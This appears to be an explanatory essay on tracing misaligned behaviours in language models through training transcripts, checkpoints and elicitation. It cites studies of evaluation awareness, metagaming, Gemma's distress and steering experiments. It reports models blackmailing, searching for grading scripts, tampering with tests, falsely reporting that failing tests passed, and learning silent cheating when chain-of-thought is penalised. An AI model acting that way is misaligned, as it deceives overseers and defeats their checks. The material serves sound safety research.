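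In the follow-up, the researchers studied why removing SFT responses that display an unwanted trait often fails to remove the trait. Besides negative emotion, they examined date confusion, in which Gemini doubts that the year is 2026, and a contrived scenario in which the model could resort to blackmail. They trained the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model, and varied the teacher model that wrote the responses. Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the teacher and disappeared with Olmo's original responses.

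Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when Olmo's prompts replaced Gemini's, and it depended little on the teacher. The team suspects that something specific to Gemini's SFT prompts contributes to it, but did not investigate further. Pretraining also seems to contribute, because the pretrained Olmo model showed much less negative emotion than Gemini after training on the same data.

The researchers looked at the 734 prompts for which either teacher's response mentioned a date. Using Gemini's responses on only those prompts produced date confusion, and using Olmo's responses on only those prompts prevented it. Dropping the prompts had almost no effect. Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 prompts that led to roleplay. The remaining data may contain milder examples of each trait, or may imply a character who has the trait, and the researchers cannot yet tell which. At least in SFT, a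 developer could find and delete every transcript that shows a behaviour and still get a model that has it.

The teacher effect also complicates the phrase "earlier stages of training". The team points out that a teacher model might acquire a behaviour through RL and pass it on to the student through its responses. The transcripts in which the behaviour was rewarded would then come from the teacher's training run, so a search of the student's transcripts would miss them.

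### Evaluation awareness across checkpoints

The Gemini result fits poorly with Geodesic Research's suspicion that long capabilities training may be the most critical source of misalignment. Evidence from OpenAI fits it better. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in models, compared checkpoints (saved copies of a model) from early and late in part of the RL that produced OpenAI's o3. This part focused on capabilities and came before any safety training. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) revisited the result in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, on OpenAI's alignment blog. On a set of alignment tests, the model said it suspected it was in such a test in 2% of attempts at the early checkpoint and 20.6% at the late one.

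The RL tasks included no alignment tests. When the researchers gave the checkpoints hard engineering problems, none of the checkpoints voiced suspicion of an alignment test. If the training tasks resembled those problems, a search of the RL transcripts for remarks about alignment tests might have found nothing, even as such remarks became ten times more common elsewhere. A broader search for "metagaming", the post's term for reasoning about grading or oversight outside the task's story, could have done better, because metagaming increased on both kinds of test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about Apollo's work, Hobbhahn (2025) adds that the late checkpoint quite regularly searched its files for the script that would grade it.

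Longer reasoning does not explain the rise in metagaming. In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, metagaming increased while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The study does not report whether attempts with metagaming earned more reward during training. OpenAI thinks metagaming may be broadly useful for earning reward, which would explain the increase. Spillover from some other habit that RL was strengthening would also explain it. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* documents a related change during capabilities-focused RL, in which a model came to favour hints about the reward over direct instructions.

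The two companies' results can both be right because they come from different models and different tests. The o3 comparison also stops before safety training, whereas the Gemini comparison uses finished models. Between the late o3 checkpoint and the released model, further training reduced metagaming from 54.9% to 2.7% on the log test, barely changed it on an impossible coding task (62.1% to 58.3%), and raised it from 23.5% to 54.5% on a test of deliberate underperformance. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the fall on the log test reflects better motives or only less talk about them.

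The origin of evaluation awareness may also vary between models. As Hobbhahn understands it, evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5 came mostly from alignment fine-tuning, though he invited a colleague to correct him. He also describes a small training run meant to reduce scheming, in which the researchers first removed responses that showed evaluation awareness. Evaluation awareness still rose during training, much as date confusion persisted in Gemini despite filtering of its SFT data.

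Outsiders can make a similar comparison with OLMo 3, whose developer releases checkpoints from every stage of training. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) discusses two versions of the model's 32-billion-parameter reasoning variant with the same pretrained model, SFT data and RL data. The version with about three more weeks of RL voiced awareness of being evaluated roughly twice as often.

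Comparing checkpoints is a better way to find out where a behaviour came from than searching a single pile of transcripts. If 11% of the transcripts contain a behaviour, the rate may have been 11% throughout training, or it may have risen from 2% to 20%. Sorting the transcripts by date helps only partly, because the mix of tasks can change during training. A checkpoint comparison gives every saved copy of the model the same prompts, so a change in the tasks cannot explain a change in the behaviour. It can start with the copy saved just before RL, which shows how the model behaved before that training. It can also include prompts that training never used, such as the questions that Alice refuses.

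A rise in a behaviour's frequency between two checkpoints does not show which rewards caused it. To find out, a developer would have to repeat the training from the earlier checkpoint with the suspected rewards changed. One repeat might not be enough, since in Geodesic's simulations chance alone produced different habits from the same starting point.

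## What does a discovered behaviour, or an empty search, say about alignment?

A behaviour found in training transcripts is weak evidence about alignment until someone reproduces it, measures how often it occurs, finds its cause and tests whether it changes what the model does. An empty search puts an upper bound on how common a behaviour is, but only if the grader would have recognised it and the transcripts cover the situations that matter.

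In Google DeepMind's agenda, unusual behaviours can supply proxy tasks or evidence for or against alignment. Supplying proxy tasks is easier, because almost any quirk that researchers can trigger repeatedly will do, even a harmless one. A behaviour is evidence about alignment only if it is connected to the model's goals or actions.

### Expressed distress in Gemma

Outsiders cannot examine the transcripts in which Gemini 3 Pro expressed frustration, but they can study similar outbursts in Gemma, Google's family of open models. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) asked nine models from seven families questions and repeatedly rejected their answers. The questions included unsolvable number puzzles, factual questions, requests for an opinion, and prompts from real users. An LLM judge scored 4,000 responses per model for expressed frustration, from 0 to 10. A mild apology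 scored 1 or 2, and a score of 5 or above counted as high.

By the eighth turn, more than 70% of responses from the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 scored 5 or higher, compared with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, and its worst responses degenerated into long rows of sad faces. Gemini 2.5 Flash also berated itself but remained coherent.

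In their post about the paper, *gemma needs help*, the researchers add that Gemma's frustration fell almost to zero when the user replied "Ok" instead of rejecting its answer, even on impossible puzzles. Its frustration therefore depended more on being told it was wrong than on failing. The pretrained Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models expressed distress at broadly similar rates, but later training raised the rate in Gemma and lowered it in the other two.

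Soligo and colleagues then removed most of the distress with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one response over another in each of a set of pairs. They used 280 pairs, each with a calm and a frustrated response to the same number puzzle. The share of high-frustration responses fell from 35% to 0.3% on average, including on questions that were not puzzles, and scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks did not drop. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 650 calm responses did not work, and one version slightly increased the distress. DPO did little to help the model recover once distressed. When the researchers had it continue an already highly distressed response, 38% of the continuations still scored 5 or higher.

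The fix might have changed only what Gemma writes, so the researchers checked its internals in two ways. First, they repeated the training on selected layers. Training only layers 40 onwards, out of 62, had little effect, whereas training only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as training every layer. If the fix had changed only the wording, training the last layers would probably have been enough.

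The other check measured how strongly the middle layers favoured about 1,200 emotion words, compared with ordinary conversations. In one frustrated conversation, the anger score averaged 0.6 standard deviations above normal by the end of the first turn. When the DPO model processed the same text, its scores for anger and sadness never exceeded 0.2.

Both results suggest that the fix changed more than the wording. The word measure could still miss a state not closely linked to emotional vocabulary, and the researchers acknowledge having no independent record of hidden emotions to test it against. They warn that the same kind of fix, applied to a more capable model, might remove the expression and leave its cause in place. They would prefer that developers prevent the problem earlier in training.

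### From a finding to evidence about alignment

Expressed distress is most informative about a model's reliability. A model that gives up or deletes a user's project during an outburst is less dependable, whatever caused it. The distress is much weaker evidence about the model's goals. A model might write "I am a failure" because it is strongly disposed to satisfy the user, because it is playing a part, or because people in its training data wrote that way when stuck. Soligo and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation is right. Their work also does not settle whether the model feels anything, though they think the possibility deserves attention on welfare grounds.

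To learn more, researchers first have to reproduce the behaviour outside training, because a training transcript may come from a broken task or from an early version of the model that later training changed. The tests on Gemma do not reproduce the Gemini 3 Pro finding, because they also covered Gemini 2.5 but not Gemini 3, and they used a different trigger. Google DeepMind linked the outbursts to contradictory or impossible situations, whereas Gemma expressed little distress over impossible puzzles unless the user rejected its answers.

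The 70% frequency applies to conversations in which the user rejects every answer, and few real conversations are like that. It is useful for comparing models, but estimating the behaviour's base rate requires a random sample of ordinary use or of training.

To find the cause of a behaviour, investigators change one feature of the situation at a time, as the researchers did when they replaced the rejections with "Ok". When a model takes a harmful action, Google DeepMind wants to establish whether the model was scheming or merely confused, because confusion can be fixed in the ordinary way but scheming warrants an alarm. The team gathers evidence about a specific incident and does not try to prove that a model is aligned in general. It used this approach to trace Gemini 2.5 Pro's apparent self-preservation to ambiguous instructions.

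The remaining question is whether the behaviour, or whatever produces it, affects the model's actions. Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Breaking Bad* by altering the internal state of Qwen3.6-27B. They had the model write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, without emotional words or any mention of cheating. They used the average difference in internal activity between the two sets as a "task badness" direction, which they could add to or subtract from the model's state.

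They gave the model programming tasks whose tests contradicted each other, so that it could pass only by cheating. Task badness rose over the ten turns before the model tampered with a test. On one task, subtracting a moderate amount of the task-badness direction cut cheating from 97% of attempts to 39%, and the model kept trying honest fixes for longer. Subtracting twice as much eliminated cheating, but only because the model could hardly recognise failure any more. In 13 of 20 attempts, it repeatedly reported that failing tests had passed.

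The result supports a causal link in this model, but a high level of task badness is not a reliable sign of cheating. Among the attempts without cheating, 73% at some point reached the level at which other attempts cheated. In GPT-OSS-20B, the direction was high in failing attempts whether or not the model went on to cheat.

It is also doubtful that the direction represents an emotion. The words it promotes are mostly about attempts and inability, while a separate direction for desperation promotes words such as "despair". In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influence how often it hacks rewards, blackmails and flatters. They stress that this does not imply any subjective experience. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, argues that such directions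 may instead track the model's situation, such as running out of options, which people tend to describe in emotional terms.

Peiris cites experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which strengthening the desperation direction made the model hack rewards more often, though its text showed no sign of desperation. Weakening the calm direction also increased reward hacking, but this time the text was visibly agitated. A grader that looks for emotional language would therefore catch only the second case. In Claude Mythos Preview, strengthening positive emotions increased destructive actions, so a cheerful transcript does not guarantee that the model behaved well.

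Google DeepMind could run a simpler test on the transcripts it already has. For each task that produced outbursts, it could compare how often the model cheated in frustrated and calm attempts, and how often the model honestly reported that the task was impossible. If the model was just as honest in the frustrated attempts, the outbursts would look like a matter of style. If it cheated more often in them, the team would have a reason to investigate why, though the comparison alone would not show that frustration caused the cheating.

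### What an empty search rules out

If a grader reads n random, independent transcripts and the true rate of a behaviour is p, the probability of finding no cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). This probability falls to 5% when np is about 3, so the 95% upper bound on the rate after finding no cases is about 3/n (the "rule of three"). Finding no cases in 30,000 transcripts therefore still allows a rate of 1 in 10,000. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives 29,956 as the exact number of trials needed for that bound.

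Even at a rate of 1 in 10,000, a widely used model could show the behaviour a hundred times a day. We can learn about common behaviours from the bound, but very little about rare ones, which may be more dangerous.

It also assumes a perfect grader. If the grader recognises only a share s of the true cases, the bound becomes 3/(sn).

| Random transcripts with no case found | Bound if the grader catches every case | Bound if it catches half | Bound if it catches a tenth |
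|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

If the grader cannot recognise a behaviour, s is zero and there is no bound, however many transcripts it reads. Planted examples cannot help here, because researchers can only plant behaviours they have already thought of.

RL transcripts are not independent either, because the model attempts each task many times and those attempts tend to be similar. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of attempts per task and ρ is the correlation between them. With ten attempts per task and a correlation of 0.1, 30,000 transcripts give as much information as about 15,800 independent ones, and the bound rises to roughly 1 in 5,300. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation, but similarity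 between attempts always makes an empty search less informative.

The sample must also represent the model that the developer releases. Transcripts from a training run come from many slightly different models, and the bound applies to the behaviour's average rate across them. If a behaviour appeared only in the last 1% of the run, a random 30,000 transcripts would include about 300 from that period, which can rule out only rates above 1 in 100.

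Deployment may be entirely different from training. Finding no unusual behaviour in one set of situations gives no bound on what happens in another unless there is a reason to think the two are alike. They were not alike in the persona experiment, where Alice's refusals never appeared in the RL transcripts.

Finally, the model must not behave differently when it believes that someone is testing it. A model may behave well when it suspects a test and badly elsewhere, but suspicion can also make its behaviour worse. Shah and Farquhar report that Gemini sometimes behaved worse when it recognised an evaluation, because it took the exercise as a test of strategic ability. Evidence of evaluation awareness in training transcripts is therefore a reason to distrust other results from the same search.

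### Provoking the behaviour

The agenda's remark that failing to elicit misbehaviour is "a good sign" is about building situations designed to bring out a behaviour, as the repeated rejections did for Gemma. A transcript search can find only behaviours that the model had an opportunity to show during training. RL offers many opportunities to cheat and often rewards it. An empty search for cheating is therefore more reassuring than an empty search for, say, attempts to copy the model's weights, which few training tasks would make possible or useful.

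Kaur shows that a good attempt at elicitation can reveal much more than passive testing. Let q₁ be the probability that the attempt produces misbehaviour in an unsafe model and q₀ the probability that it does so in an acceptable one. If the attempt produces no misbehaviour, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). With q₁ at 0.9 and q₀ at 0.1, one such result divides the odds by nine. A passive test that compares harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 would need about 4,400 prompts without harm to reduce the odds as much.

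These probabilities are invented, and the calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of q₁. To measure q₁, researchers need to try their method on a model they know has the behaviour and count how often the behaviour appears. If an unsafe model detects the test and behaves well, q₁ drops towards q₀, and a failed attempt gives almost no evidence about whether the model is safe. A hundred messages from an expert, each adapted to the last reply, count as one attempt.

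*failing to ragebait the new gemma* (Dhoot and Shah, 2026) is a real example of failed elicitation. Dhoot and Shah applied the repeated-rejection test to Gemma 4 and found much less frustration than in Gemma 3. When they rewrote the model's first six replies to sound more frustrated, Gemma 4 calmed down in its next replies, whereas Gemma 3 had continued in the same tone. Because the same methods work on Gemma 3, their failure on Gemma 4 is meaningful evidence that this particular habit has weakened. The researchers do not know what changed between the two models and do not consider their attempts exhaustive.

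LLM agents can now run such tests at scale, trying many scenarios and scoring the results. In their July 2026 review of the laboratory's work, Shah and Farquhar call this automated auditing "very tractable" but write that it is unclear whether it matters for existential safety. An evaluation that could catch a model deliberately hiding its aims would matter a great deal, but they consider it very hard to build. The laboratory also gives models opportunities for sabotage in situations taken from real deployment, which makes the test harder to recognise. Shah and Farquhar expect this to catch some early schemers, but probably not the very competent ones. Searching RL transcripts is practical today but has much the same limitation, since it works best on models that are not trying to hide anything.

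### Training against what a search finds

Penalising an unwelcome thought found in the chain of thought is risky because the penalty applies to the text and may not change the underlying behaviour. Suppose honest attempts at a hard task earn 0.4 on average and cheating earns 1. If the developer subtracts 0.8 whenever a grader sees the model admit in its thoughts that it is cheating, cheating with an admission earns 0.2, but cheating without one still earns 1. Training would then favour silent cheating, so the transcripts would show fewer admissions even as the model cheated more.

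A model's written thoughts are useful evidence as long as nobody trains against them. Shah and Farquhar argue that on difficult tasks a model has to reason in text to succeed, so the text must contain information about what it is doing. This argument applies better to a complicated plan to evade oversight than to frustration, which a model does not need to write down to solve anything. Outbursts may therefore be among the first things to disappear if training penalises the thoughts. Soligo and colleagues similarly warn that suppressing emotion in the chain of thought could remove a useful monitoring signal without treating the cause. Their own fix trained Gemma 3's replies, because that model does not write a separate chain of thought.

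Dhoot and Shah found that Gemma 4's replies became more frustrated while its reasoning stayed calm, whereas in Claude Sonnet 4.6 frustration rose in both, though the error bars are wide. Gemma 4's calm reasoning could mean that the frustration in its replies is superficial, or that something in training discouraged frustrated thoughts. The transcripts would look the same either way, so deciding between these explanations would require details of the training or an examination of the model's internals.

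Some uses of the chain of thought in training are more dangerous than others, and Google DeepMind has developed a framework for judging when a developer can optimise it safely. An even safer approach is to repair the cause of the behaviour, for example by removing an impossible task or closing a loophole in the scoring, and then search again. If the developer instead uses the grader's verdicts as a penalty, a later search with the same grader has little value, because the model has been trained to produce text that the grader does not flag.
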